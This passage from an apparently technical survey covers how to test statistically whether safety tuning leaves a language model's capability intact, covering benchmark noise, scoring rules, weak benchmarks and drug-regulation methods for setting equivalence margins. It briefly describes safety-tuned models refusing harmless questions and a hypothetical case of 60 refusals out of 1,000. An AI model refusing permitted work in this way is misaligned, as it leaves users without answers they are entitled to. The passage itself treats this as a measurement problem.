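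| *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*: full and truncated probabilities, calibration error | ±0.02 | fixed in advance | four conditions | equivalent |
| *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*: three pairs of conditions, Brier score | ±0.015 | registered in advance | 198 questions | inconclusive |
| Choi and colleagues: English and Korean puzzles, accuracy | ±10 points | tolerance of the difficulty levels | 900 pairs per model in the paired test | 12 of 12 models equivalent |

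Only Gringras, Scharrenberg and Sun justify their margins by what would matter in practice. Choi and colleagues' margin is much wider than their data required. With 900 pairs, 10% of them discordant, TOST has 80% power at a margin of ±3.1 points when two conditions are truly equal. With a margin of ±5 points, the model with the largest significant difference, 4.8 points, could not have passed.

None of the comparisons in the table is between a safety-tuned model and the checkpoint it came from. Gringras's study is the best template for such a comparison because it combines a preset margin, paired answers and separate results for each benchmark. A developer with only one model would have less precision than Gringras, whose intervals draw on six models' answers to the same questions. For ReAct on TruthfulQA, his interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the observed difference. With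 one model, the same 817 questions and a discordance of 10%, it would extend 1.8 points. The model could then pass at ±2 points only if its score changed by less than 0.2 points, which means a net change of at most one question.

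## Repeated measurements of noise, scoring and benchmark limits

An equivalence test compares scores, and scores can change when capability does not. A model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, or a scoring program may mark a correct answer wrong. A score can also stay the same when capability has fallen, because the benchmark is too easy or too hard, or because its answers were in the model's training data.

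### Running the same test again

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured the first kind of change by running each configuration 30 times, across 12 models, 10 reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model or searching among its answers) and six tasks. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the best strategy beat the next best in only 77% of runs. With the temperature set to zero, so that a model always picks its most probable word, scores varied about as much as at a temperature of 0.7, and sometimes more.

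Agents' scores also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, using three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If two models each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between a single run of each has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which is already too large for TOST to show equivalence within ±2 points.

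Averaging many answers reduces this noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, a 2026 study, averages 32 answers per problem. It evaluated fixed checkpoints with three sampling seeds, and the standard deviation across repeats was 0.2 to 0.8 points on 83 problems from one mathematics competition and 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30 problems from another. Every repeat used the same problems, so these figures leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems, which more repeats cannot reduce.

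The benefit of repeated answers depends on which models are compared. For pairs of different models on MATH500, Wang finds that the standard error from the choice of questions is typically less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of the error from randomness. A safety-tuned model and its reference are more like those two training runs, so repeated answers may be especially useful for comparing them.

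### Prompt wording and training runs

Small changes to a prompt also change scores. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) asked models to write test cases for Python programs at a temperature of zero, using four prompts with the same meaning. The standard deviation across prompts was between 0.7 and 2.9 points. The study calls this acceptable, but it is large for an equivalence test with a margin of ±2 points.

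If both models receive the same prompt, any effect it has on both equally cancels out. The comparison suffers only if the tuned model reacts differently, which it might if safety tuning has made it respond more cautiously to certain words. Formatting can matter even more than wording. Singh removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, for one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its score fell from 57.5% to 47.5% on 200 GSM8K problems but rose from 41.5% to 46.0% on 400 MMLU questions.

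Training also adds noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with only the random seed changed, which altered the order of the data and the starting values of the LoRA parameters. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, with the models always set to output their most probable word, scores varied between runs by about twice the ±3.4 points that the choice of questions would produce.

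Other training recipes vary less between runs. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) trained a small Gemma model three times and found standard deviations of 0.1 points on MMLU and 1.0 on the much smaller GPQA Diamond when the model reasoned before answering. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, most standard deviations over three seeds were between one and three points, but one reached 6.9 on programming. But with only three runs, an observed standard deviation of one point is compatible with a true one from about 0.5 to 6.3 points.

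Reinforcement learning can be even noisier. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about five points between runs. At that noise level, detecting a true improvement of five points would take 16 runs of each version, and detecting one of two points about 99. By the TOST formula, showing that such a recipe stays within two points of one fixed reference checkpoint would take about 54 runs, even with unlimited questions.

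Singh's compression experiment shows why a bigger benchmark cannot solve this problem. Changing only the text sample used to compress a model gave standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points on MMLU. Because MMLU is so large, the choice of questions contributed a standard error of only 0.4 points. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, the two sources of variation were similar in size.

Variation across questions can also prevent a finding of equivalence when variation across runs would not. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on preferences between pairs of answers about company filings. This was not safety training, but the design would suit it. Yuan registered a margin of ±5 points, trained eight versions with different seeds, and required the 90% intervals across runs and across questions to both lie inside the margin. On a task with structured tool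 calls, the average loss was 3.5 points. The interval across runs, calculated from the reported standard deviation, was about −4.6 to −2.5, so the runs alone would have shown equivalence. But the interval across the 160 questions extended beyond −5, so the result did not meet the requirement for equivalence.

Safety measurements also need to be repeated. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same ordinary instructions and gave them 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

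### Questions from the same subject

Kotawala examined how related questions affect the ranking of ten leading open models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. He calls a pair of models ranked next to each other unresolved if the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved when he treated the questions as independent, and this rose to six when he grouped the questions by subject.

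The clearest example is the models ranked fourth and fifth, which differ by 6.6 points. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect this difference. But much of it comes from a few subjects. The correlation within a subject is only 0.036, yet with about 859 questions per subject, this correlation multiplies the variance by 31.5 and raises the number of questions needed to 13,621, more than the benchmark has.

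Other ways of grouping gave between five and nine unresolved pairs, while random groups left the number at four, as expected. The right grouping depends on the claim. An evaluator has to treat these 14 subjects as a sample if the claim is about knowledge in general, but not if it is about these subjects alone.

The same correction can change the result of an equivalence test. In the earlier comparison of s1.1-7B before and after QLoRA safety tuning, the MMLU-Pro score fell by 0.5 points, with an interval of −1.0 to 0.0 at 10% discordance. With Kotawala's median correction, which multiplies the variance by 1.88, the interval becomes about −1.2 to +0.2, and the model still passes at ±2. With his largest correction, the interval becomes −3.2 to +2.2, and the model fails. Nobody has published the subject-level results that would show which correction applies.

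| Source of variation | Do more questions reduce it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | yes | several answers to each question |
| Choice of questions | yes | nothing else |
| Related questions | only if they come from new groups | more subjects or passages |
| Prompt wording | only the part that differs between questions | several wordings |
| Training seed | no | more training runs |
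| Scoring rule | no | a better rule, checked by hand |

### How the scoring rule can decide the verdict

GSM8K's standard evaluation software has two filters for finding the final answer in a model's response. The strict filter requires a fixed format, while the flexible one takes the last number. Singh applied both to the same 1,000 responses from a Qwen model and measured 23.2% accuracy with the strict filter and 56.6% with the flexible one. The strict filter rejected 617 responses, 336 of them correct, because the model put a dollar sign before the number. This result comes from one small model on one benchmark, but the difference between filters was larger than the effect of any compression method he tested.

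Recent frontier models have the same problem. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tests models on linguistics olympiad problems. Light repairs to answer formatting raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0.

A flexible filter also makes mistakes. In *zip2zip++* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model often solved the GSM8K problem and then wrote an unrelated one, so the last number in its response belonged to the wrong problem. The model scored 49% with the flexible filter, 66% with the strict one, and 70% with a rule that combined the two.

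These errors matter because they often affect the two models unequally. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of storing a model's intermediate results in less memory. One had an advantage under strict scoring, but under flexible scoring the two solved nearly the same number of problems, 816 and 818.

A strict filter can therefore produce an apparent safety tax when the tuned model has only changed how it writes its answers. It can also hide a real safety tax. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), the unmodified Qwen model scored 0 out of 200, mainly because it did not end its responses with the required answer line. Spot checks found that its reasoning often reached the right answer. If further training teaches such a model the format, its score will rise even if its reasoning gets worse.

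### Refusals and unreadable answers

Safety tuning can make both problems worse, because the model picks up the style of the training examples and learns to refuse. The following hypothetical results are for a model that refuses 60 of 1,000 harmless questions after safety tuning.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0 | 60 |
| Correct | 800 | 752 |
| Score on all questions | 80.0% | 75.2% |
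| Score on answered questions | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The score on all questions, which reflects what users experience, has fallen by almost five points, while the score on answered questions, which is closer to a measure of ability, has not changed. A paper should report both scores and the share of refusals, and state which score the equivalence claim is about.

The second score can mislead if the refused questions are unusual. For example, if the model mostly refuses difficult chemistry questions, the remaining 940 are easier than the full set. The evaluator should therefore compare the two models on those same 940 questions. If the reference model got 770 of them right, the tuned model got 18 fewer, a loss that the table does not show. This comparison doesn't test whether the tuned model can answer the other 60 questions, but the evaluator can reword them and ask again.

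Many evaluations drop refusals from scoring. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes refusals and answers that its software cannot read, which is harmless there because they make up only 71 of 102,048 responses. After safety tuning, the number could be much larger. The developers of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals. That makes sense for ranking models by skill, but an evaluator who did the same when measuring the effect of safety tuning would leave out part of the drop in performance it causes.

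Rescoring unreadable answers is better than excluding them. Yuan sorts responses into four groups: exact matches, correct answers in a different form, wrong answers, and responses that break the required format. The capability score counts the first two groups as correct, and Yuan reports the share of broken formats separately. Partway through training, the average score for extracting details from filings was 61.6% under strict matching and 98.8% under the tolerant rule. The model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Yuan fixed the tolerant rule before the main experiment, so Yuan could not adjust it to produce a favorable result.

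### Benchmarks that cannot register a loss

An insensitive benchmark is more dangerous than a noisy one because it makes equivalence easier to show, whereas noise usually makes it harder. If 90% of the questions are so easy that both models always answer them correctly, and safety tuning lowers the score on the rest by 15 points, the overall score falls by only 1.5 points. With enough questions, the tuned model will then pass an equivalence test with a margin of ±2 points.

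Scores near chance have a similar effect. A reference model that scores 26% on four-option questions could lose all its knowledge of the subject while its score fell by only one point. If a test requires written answers, two models that get every question wrong have identical scores and look equivalent. Singh left a 1-billion-parameter Llama model out of his experiment because it would have scored close to zero on GSM8K.

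Benchmark developers try to remove or repair tasks that every model solves and tasks that no model can solve. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks that all the latest models solved five times out of five. Snorkel AI describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, some of which could not detect a loss of capability because they gave agents too little time or memory for a valid solution to finish.

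Leaked questions are harder to spot because the scores may look reasonable. If a model saw the answers during pretraining, it may still remember them after losing the ability to work them out. If it can recite the answers to 30% of the questions, a ten-point drop on new questions would appear as a seven-point drop on the benchmark. OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified had become contaminated and had design flaws, and concluded that it no longer meaningfully measured software skills. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed two tasks whose solutions were public.

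### A control that must fail

Medical researchers call the missing property assay sensitivity, which is a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective one. Without it, a useless drug can look equivalent to a good one. For language models, the evaluator can add a control by deliberately weakening a copy of the reference model and running the same test on it. If the weakened copy also passes, the safety-tuned model's pass is not evidence that its capability is unchanged.

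DirectRefusal training would provide a weakened model, but if that model has lost 40 points on MATH500, testing it would reveal little about whether the test can detect a three-point loss. Testing a series of increasingly damaged copies, made for example with heavier compression, would show how large a loss must be before the test detects it.

The control should fail because it shows a clear loss, preferably with its whole interval below −m, and not just because its interval is wide. A test with 20 questions has such wide intervals that almost every model fails it.

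*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* includes a control of this sort. The setup using GPT-5.3-chat was found equivalent to GPT-5.2 within ±5 points, but GPT-4.1, a weaker model, failed the same test on the same 635 items. GPT-4.1 scored 8.4 points below GPT-5.2 (90% interval −11.8 to −4.9) and 12.6 points below Opus 4.6 (−15.9 to −9.3). The evaluation could clearly detect losses of this size, though a model only six points worse would have been a harder test.

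*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) used a control whose difference was much closer to the margin. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router sends each token to a few of the model's small subnetworks. The paper compared how well models with five router designs predicted text, using a margin of 0.03 in the prediction loss. All ten pairs of designs were equivalent. A standard router with 5.3 times as many parameters beat the best of the five by 0.033, just outside the margin, so the measurement could detect a difference of about the size that mattered.

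Neither study deliberately weakened a model, and Ternovtsii and Bilak's control was better than the others. For safety tuning, a weakened copy would be more informative because the main worry is a loss of capability. That copy also has to be tested on the same benchmark as the safety-tuned model. Yuan's test detected a 30-point loss on one task, but that doesn't show it could have detected a loss on another task, where the model scored close to 100%.

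### Abilities that the benchmarks leave out

A narrow choice of benchmarks can miss a large loss. Yuan's model was equivalent to its starting checkpoint on the extraction task, with a difference of −0.55 points, but it lost 30 points on the task of sorting users' questions into five categories. All the questions came from the same field, so a developer who had tested only extraction could have reported in good faith that the training preserved capability.

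The test setting can affect a score as much as the task does. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* compared seven systems through the programming interface that evaluators normally use and through the public chatbot. Scores from one did not reliably predict scores from the other. Potatmitis and colleagues also found that much of the variation in their scores came from particular systems doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks.

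Long agentic tasks are the most important omission, because small losses can add up over many steps. Suppose an agent must get all 100 steps of a task right and errors are independent. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes the task 37% of the time, and one that succeeds at 98% finishes it 13% of the time. A one-point loss in accuracy, which could pass an equivalence test on short questions, therefore lowers the completion rate by 23 points. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the effect may be smaller, but safety tuning could also affect how well they do that.

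Across different models, scores on short benchmarks and agentic ones tend to rise together because larger and better-trained models are better at most things. Even a strong correlation between them does not show that a particular kind of training will change both by the same amount. Testing that would require a set of models evaluated on both kinds of task before and after safety tuning, but the experiments described earlier mostly used short questions in mathematics, science and programming.

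Testing agents directly is difficult because the benchmarks are small. With one attempt at each of 89 tasks and a discordance of 10%, TOST needs a margin of about ±9.8 points to reach 80% power. Repeated attempts can make up for much of the shortage of tasks. Suppose the discordance on SWE-bench Verified is 20%, and that randomness in the answers adds more noise than the choice of tasks, to the same degree that Wang found for two training runs from one checkpoint. A margin of ±2 points would then require about 4,280 tasks with one attempt at each, but the benchmark's 500 tasks would be enough with 11 attempts at each.

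## Medical rules and statistical theory on setting the margin

The number of questions an equivalence test needs depends on the margin, yet researchers who compare language models often choose a margin of two or five points with little explanation. Drug regulators have had to justify their margins for decades, because too wide a margin lets a worse medicine onto the market.

### Fixed limits for copies of a drug

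Before regulators approve a generic copy of a drug, they check that it delivers about as much of the active substance into the blood as the original. The whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must lie between 80% and 125%. These limits treat both drugs alike, because if the copy delivers 80% as much as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the copy. On a natural-log scale, this rule is TOST with a margin of ±0.223.

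Limits this wide would be useless for benchmark scores, since a model that scored 80% could fall to 64% and still pass. Their advantage is that manufacturers don't choose them. Campbell and Gustafson quote a European regulatory committee on what a company may do after seeing its data. The company may report an interval of 0.90 to 1.15, even though it is narrower than the limits. But if the interval runs from 0.75 to 1.20, the company may not widen the limits to ±25%, because it would obviously be fitting them to the data. Language models have no agreed limits of this kind.

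### Preserving part of an established effect

No single limit suits every new drug. If an effective treatment already exists for a serious disease, researchers usually cannot ethically give patients a placebo, and the international guideline ICH E10 generally advises against it. The company instead compares its drug with the existing one and tries to show that it is not much worse. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines two margins for such trials:

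- M1 is the whole effect that the existing drug presumably has over a placebo. A new drug that is worse by M1 may do nothing at all.
- M2 is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable. It can never be larger than M1 and is usually smaller.

FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the older drug streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1 points. To be cautious, FDA used the lower limit as M1. It required a new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase of 1.05 points in the death rate, and FDA approved the drug.

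FDA treats the two margins differently when a trial narrowly misses them. A drug that fails to rule out a loss of M1 has not been shown to work. But M2 is a matter of judgment, so FDA might accept a trial showing that the new drug keeps at least 48% of the old drug's effect instead of the planned 50%.

The usual share is 50% partly because preserving 60% or more would often make trials impractically large. In comments on FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, called the choice of share subjective and argued that ruling out a loss of M1 should be enough to show that a drug works.

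The European regulator, EMA, objects to the share for a different reason. Its *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft that was open for comment until May 2026, accepts a preserved share as a safeguard when a company only wants to show that its drug beats a placebo. For a claim that the drug is nearly as good as the existing one, EMA also wants the loss judged by what it would mean for patients. If the existing drug has a very large effect, losing even a modest share of it could be serious. If a stricter margin would need too many patients, EMA opposes choosing "an arbitrary achievable margin" instead. The company should then admit that it cannot show what it wanted to show.

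Sometimes no margin can be set. By 1993, six large placebo-controlled trials had tested whether aspirin prevents death after a heart attack. In the largest, 10.9% of patients on aspirin died, against 9.7% on placebo, and the six results together were compatible with no effect. The FDA concludes that aspirin could not be the comparison drug in a non-inferiority trial for this use, because it has no established benefit to preserve.

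A drug company has to estimate M1 from old trials and assume that the existing drug still works as well as it did then. An evaluator of language models needs neither the old data nor the assumption, because they can run an older or weaker model on the same questions and the same day as the tuned model and its reference. The medical counterpart is a trial with the new drug, the existing drug and a placebo. EMA considers this the best design scientifically, but often hard to justify ethically.

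### Ximelagatran and the two-point margin

Warfarin prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. In the early 2000s, the SPORTIF III and SPORTIF V trials tested ximelagatran as the first oral alternative. The researchers set a margin in advance of two percentage points, the most by which the yearly rate of strokes and other dangerous clots could exceed the rate on warfarin. Both trials met this margin, and one commentary hailed a "major breakthrough". Campbell and Gustafson recount that an FDA advisory committee then judged the margin "too generous". The committee was also worried about liver damage. It decided unanimously that the drug's benefit did not outweigh its risk, and the FDA refused to approve the drug.

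The six earlier trials of warfarin against placebo show why a margin of two points was so generous. The event rates below come from FDA, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Trial | Events per year, warfarin | Events per year, placebo | Benefit of warfarin, points | Two points as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFASAK | 2.18% | 5.28% | 3.1 | 65% |
| BAATAF | 0.62% | 2.99% | 2.4 | 84% |
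| CAFA | 2.95% | 4.56% | 1.6 | 124% |
| EAFT | 4.14% | 13.3% | 9.2 | 22% |
| SPAF I | 3.08% | 8.20% | 5.1 | 39% |
| SPINAF | 1.84% | 4.97% | 3.1 | 64% |

Two extra events per 100 patients a year would have cancelled more than half of warfarin's benefit in four of the six trials, and all of it in the CAFA trial.

FDA's guidance uses SPORTIF V as a worked example, with a margin based on ratios. The six trials pooled together show that warfarin cuts the event rate by at least 47%. Patients on a drug with no effect would therefore have at least 1.898 times as many events as those on warfarin. This ratio is M1. Preserving half of warfarin's effect on a logarithmic scale gives an M2 of √1.898, or 1.378. In SPORTIF V, patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times as many events as those on warfarin, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper end is above both margins, so the trial showed neither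 that ximelagatran keeps half of warfarin's effect nor that it has any effect.

The same trial passed with the two-point margin and failed with the ratio margin because an increase of two percentage points is proportionally larger when events are rare. The two-point margin is looser than a ratio of 1.378 whenever fewer than about 5.3% of warfarin patients have an event each year, as in all six earlier trials.

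A margin set in advance can therefore still be too wide. Pre-specification prevents analysts from fitting the margin to their data, but they also have to justify the margin with reasons that reviewers can check. Evaluators who use a two-point margin for every benchmark, whatever the model's error rate, risk repeating the SPORTIF researchers' mistake.

### Margins chosen after the data

Regulators sometimes accept a margin that a trial's sponsor did not specify beforehand. A trial of the inhaled insulin Afrezza failed to show that the drug was better than another treatment, and its sponsor had not planned a non-inferiority test. FDA's reviewer applied the standard margin for insulins, 0.4 points of HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar). The upper end of the interval was 0.3, so the reviewer called Afrezza non-inferior. Campbell and Gustafson argue that a margin need only be independent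 of the data. Afrezza's margin met this condition because it was already the standard one.

In their simulations, the error rate rises further above 5% the more the margin depends on the data. It reaches 100% in the extreme case described earlier, where the analyst always picks the smallest margin that passes.

They also cite a 2003 argument by the statistician Ng about replication. The smallest margin that passes lies at the edge of the confidence interval. A second study of the same size would be about equally likely to produce a wider or narrower bound, so it would fail to confirm the claim about half the time.

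In *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, Koobs and Koning (2026) argue that researchers should report this smallest margin. They say that in many applications no natural line separates negligible differences from important ones. In a shorter article for a general audience, they add that no expert or convention can create such a line where none exists. They would therefore replace the verdict with an upper bound on the true difference. This bound is correct with 95% probability if the researcher fixes the 5% level in advance.

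The two sides count errors differently. Suppose 100 evaluators each test a model that has lost two points, and each announces the smallest margin that passes at the 5% level. About 95 correctly announce a margin above two points, and about five falsely announce a smaller one. Campbell and Gustafson consider only the cases where the claim of equivalence is false. The procedure makes that claim in all five, so by their count the error rate is 100%. Koobs and Koning count false claims among all 100 evaluators, which gives an error rate of about 5%.

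Koobs and Koning mainly argue that people can use a bound to make decisions. In the worked example with 1,000 questions, where the tuned model scored one point lower, the 90% interval ran from about −2.5 to +0.5, so the bound is 2.5 points. A customer who can tolerate a loss of three points may switch to the tuned model, while one who can tolerate only two should wait for more data. If the developer had reported only that the model failed a test at ±2 points, the first customer would have learned nothing useful. According to Koobs and Koning, a test at one fixed margin is right only if the consequences depend solely on which side of that margin the true difference lies.

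### Choosing the confidence level afterwards

The 95% guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator also picks the confidence level after seeing the data. At the 10% level, the bound in the worked example is 2.1 points, and an evaluator who wanted a smaller number might report it instead. Koobs and Koning solve this problem with e-values.

An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis and works like the payout from a $1 bet against it. It is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, it averages at most 1, so the bet at best breaks even. An e-value of 20 or more then occurs at most one time in 20, so an e-value of 20 corresponds to rejection at the 5% level. Likewise, an e-value of 100 corresponds to rejection at the 1% level. An ordinary test at the 5% level is an all-or-nothing bet that pays $20 if the test rejects the hypothesis and nothing otherwise.

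Koobs and Koning calculate an e-value against every possible margin and call the result an equivalence curve. The bound at level α, written B(α), is the smallest margin whose e-value is at least 1/α. The evaluator may look at the whole curve before choosing α, and the bound still satisfies

E[ Pr(|Δ| ≥ B(α) | α) / α ] ≤ 1.

A false bound counts as an error of size 1/α, so it counts as 20 at the 5% level and 100 at the 1% level. The average error is at most 1, no matter how the evaluator chooses α. This guarantee is weaker than the usual one in one respect, because the bounds that evaluators choose to report at the 5% level may be false more than 5% of the time.

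A simple e-value shows what this freedom costs. To test for a loss of at least m, the evaluator can calculate

e(m) = exp( λ(d + m)/SE − λ²/2 ),

where d is the observed difference and λ is a number fixed in advance. A similar formula covers a gain of m, and the evaluator uses the smaller of the two e-values. The table applies this to the worked example, where d is −1.0 and SE is 0.894. It uses λ = 2.45, which gives the tightest bound at the 5% level.

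| Level | e-value needed | Bound if the level is fixed in advance | Bound if the evaluator may choose the level later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 5% | 20 | 2.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 1% | 100 | 3.1 points | 3.8 points |

At the 5% level, an evaluator would need more than twice as many questions to get the narrower bound with this e-value. Most developers have no reason to use the extra questions, since they can easily fix the level at 5%. E-values are more useful for combining evidence. If two independent sets of questions give e-values of 4 and 5 against the same hypothesis, the evaluator can multiply them to get 20.

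### What a developer should report

A developer following Campbell and Gustafson would report the margin, when and why it was chosen, the confidence interval and the conclusion about equivalence. A developer who forgot to set a margin would report the interval without claiming equivalence, unless others had already established a standard margin. A developer following Koobs and Koning would report a bound, such as "the score changed by less than 2.5 points, with 95% confidence", or the whole equivalence curve.

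A developer can easily do both, because the bound at a fixed level is the end of the interval further from zero. The developer still needs the margin to decide whether to release the model, since that decision is yes or no. Without a margin, a developer could publish a bound of eight points and call it small. Customers whose tolerance differs from the developer's need the bound.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, follow this practice in a study of language models that score research proposals. Scores can shift when a newer version of the judge replaces the old one, and they tested whether giving both versions the same facts about a proposal would close the gap. On 128 proposals, this changed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data ruled out a change of 0.143 or more. They call 0.143 an exclusion bound and do not claim equivalence, because they took it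 from the data and had not decided beforehand what size of change would matter. In another comparison, the bound was 0.427 standard deviations, and they call that result inconclusive.

### Four ways to justify a margin for a benchmark

Medical practice suggests several ways to choose the margin for a release decision. The models in the following calculations are hypothetical.

*A loss that users would notice.* EMA wants drug companies to relate the margin to outcomes that matter to patients. It expects any difference treated as irrelevant to be smaller than the smallest difference that patients consider important. If someone gives a model 50 tasks a week, a loss of two percentage points in accuracy means one more failure a week. At 80% accuracy, the user already sees about ten failures a week, give or take three, and would probably not notice one more. But a company that runs a million tasks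 a month would have 20,000 more failures to deal with. To measure what people notice, a developer could have them work with deliberately weakened copies of the model, without telling them which copy they have, and set the margin below the smallest loss that affects their work.

If users care about long tasks, the margin for a single step has to be much smaller. In the earlier example of an agent with 99% accuracy on each of 100 steps, per-step accuracy can fall by only about 0.15 points before the completion rate falls by five points. Testing the completion rate directly, with a margin of five points, is more practical.

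*A share of the gain over the previous model.* This is the counterpart of M2. Suppose the developer's previous model scored 70% and the reference model scores 80%. If safety tuning must preserve 80% to 90% of that ten-point gain, the margin is one to two points. FDA's usual share, 50%, would allow a five-point loss. But FDA chose that share partly because patients are expensive to recruit, and benchmark questions usually cost much less.

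Under FDA's method, the developer should start from the lower confidence limit of the gain. With 1,000 questions and a discordance of 20% between the two models, the limit is 7.3 points, and the margin shrinks to between 0.7 and 1.5 points. If the limit is below zero, the developer, like the aspirin researchers, cannot derive a margin this way. The developer should measure the gain over the model that customers would otherwise use, because the gain over a very old one might be 40 points, and preserving 80% of that would allow a loss of eight points.

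*A limit on added errors.* At 95% accuracy, a loss of two percentage points raises the error rate from 5% to 7%, which is 40% more errors. The last column below gives the loss that would increase errors by 10%.

| Accuracy before tuning | More errors after a two-point loss | Loss that adds 10% more errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 5.0 points |
| 80% | 10% | 2.0 points |
| 90% | 20% | 1.0 point |
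| 95% | 40% | 0.5 points |
| 99% | 200% | 0.1 points |

This rule avoids the problem with ximelagatran, where a fixed difference was too lenient because events were rare. But the rule is itself too lenient when accuracy is low. For a model with 20% accuracy, 10% more errors means a loss of eight percentage points, or two-fifths of its correct answers. For low scores, the developer should instead limit the share of correct answers lost.

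Developers release new versions often, and each may go through another round of safety tuning. If each round lowers the model's score by two points and passes a test with a slightly wider margin, five rounds lower the score by ten points. A developer who can accept a total loss of five points over five updates should allow a loss of one point per update.

### How small losses add up

Drug researchers call this accumulation bio-creep. A second drug passes a non-inferiority trial against the first despite being slightly worse, a third does the same against the second, and after several rounds the newest drug may be little better than a placebo.

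Updated medical software carries the same risk. A manufacturer may want to retrain a diagnostic algorithm whenever new data arrive, and a regulator could approve every update that is not much worse than the version before it. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated such approval rules in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). Accuracy regularly drifted downward under rules with no guarantee about the error rate over the whole series of updates. Rules that controlled bad approvals over the series limited this drift and only slightly reduced the approval of useful updates.

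Zhang and Yang raise a similar concern about their own bounds. They tested whether revising proposals to please one judge produces gains that disappear when another judge scores them, and ruled out large effects over six rounds. They warn that their result does not rule out small effects that accumulate over many generations of a pipeline.

Dividing the total allowed loss among updates limits that total only if the developer keeps to the division every time. A more reliable method is to compare each new version with a fixed early checkpoint as well as with its immediate predecessor. Suppose every round of safety tuning lowers the score by one point. With enough questions, each version will pass against its predecessor at a margin of two points, however many rounds there are. But a version will almost certainly fail against the original checkpoint at a margin of five points by the fifth update.

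Capability training between rounds can hide the losses from safety tuning. In that case, the developer can add up the estimated losses from the separate safety stages and test the sum against the budget. If every stage is evaluated on the same questions, the errors in these estimates are correlated, and resampling whole questions gives the right standard error for the sum.

### Combining the four margins

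For the hypothetical model that scores 80%, up from 70%, the margins are as follows.

| Reason | Requirement | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Users would notice | at most one more failure in 50 tasks | 2 points |
| Share of the gain | keep 80% to 90% of ten points | 1 to 2 points |
| Added errors | at most 10% more | 2 points |
| Total budget | five points over five updates | 1 point |

A developer who accepts all four requirements has to use the smallest margin, one point. This takes many questions, because halving the margin quadruples the number needed. A developer who cannot run a test that large should follow EMA's advice and report that the evaluation could not show equivalence.

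Some developers will want a wider margin because the tuned model is safer. Drug regulators disagree on whether such an advantage justifies one. FDA allows a larger M2 when the new drug has shown an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. EMA does not let a company planning a trial widen the margin because of an assumed advantage. The company must demonstrate the advantage separately, and EMA then weighs it against any loss of effectiveness.

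EMA's approach suits safety tuning better. Everyone expects a safety-tuned model to be safer, so if that expectation justified a wider margin, almost any loss of capability could pass as "no loss". A developer can instead report that the model lost up to three points and complies with far fewer harmful requests, and let customers judge the trade-off.

### Margins based on noise

Some researchers base the margin on how much their results vary from run to run. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to forget one class of pictures, such as cats. They compared SalUn, a method that updates only the weights that seem most relevant to that class, with updating randomly chosen weights or all weights. After each one, they measured how easily someone could still recover the forgotten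 class from the model's internal representations.

One study set the margin at ±5 percentage points before testing because repeated runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of about three to four points. The researchers considered any smaller difference indistinguishable from noise between runs. On the simpler of two image collections, recovery was 93.2% with SalUn, 93.9% with random weights and 93.6% with all weights, and the three methods were equivalent within that margin.

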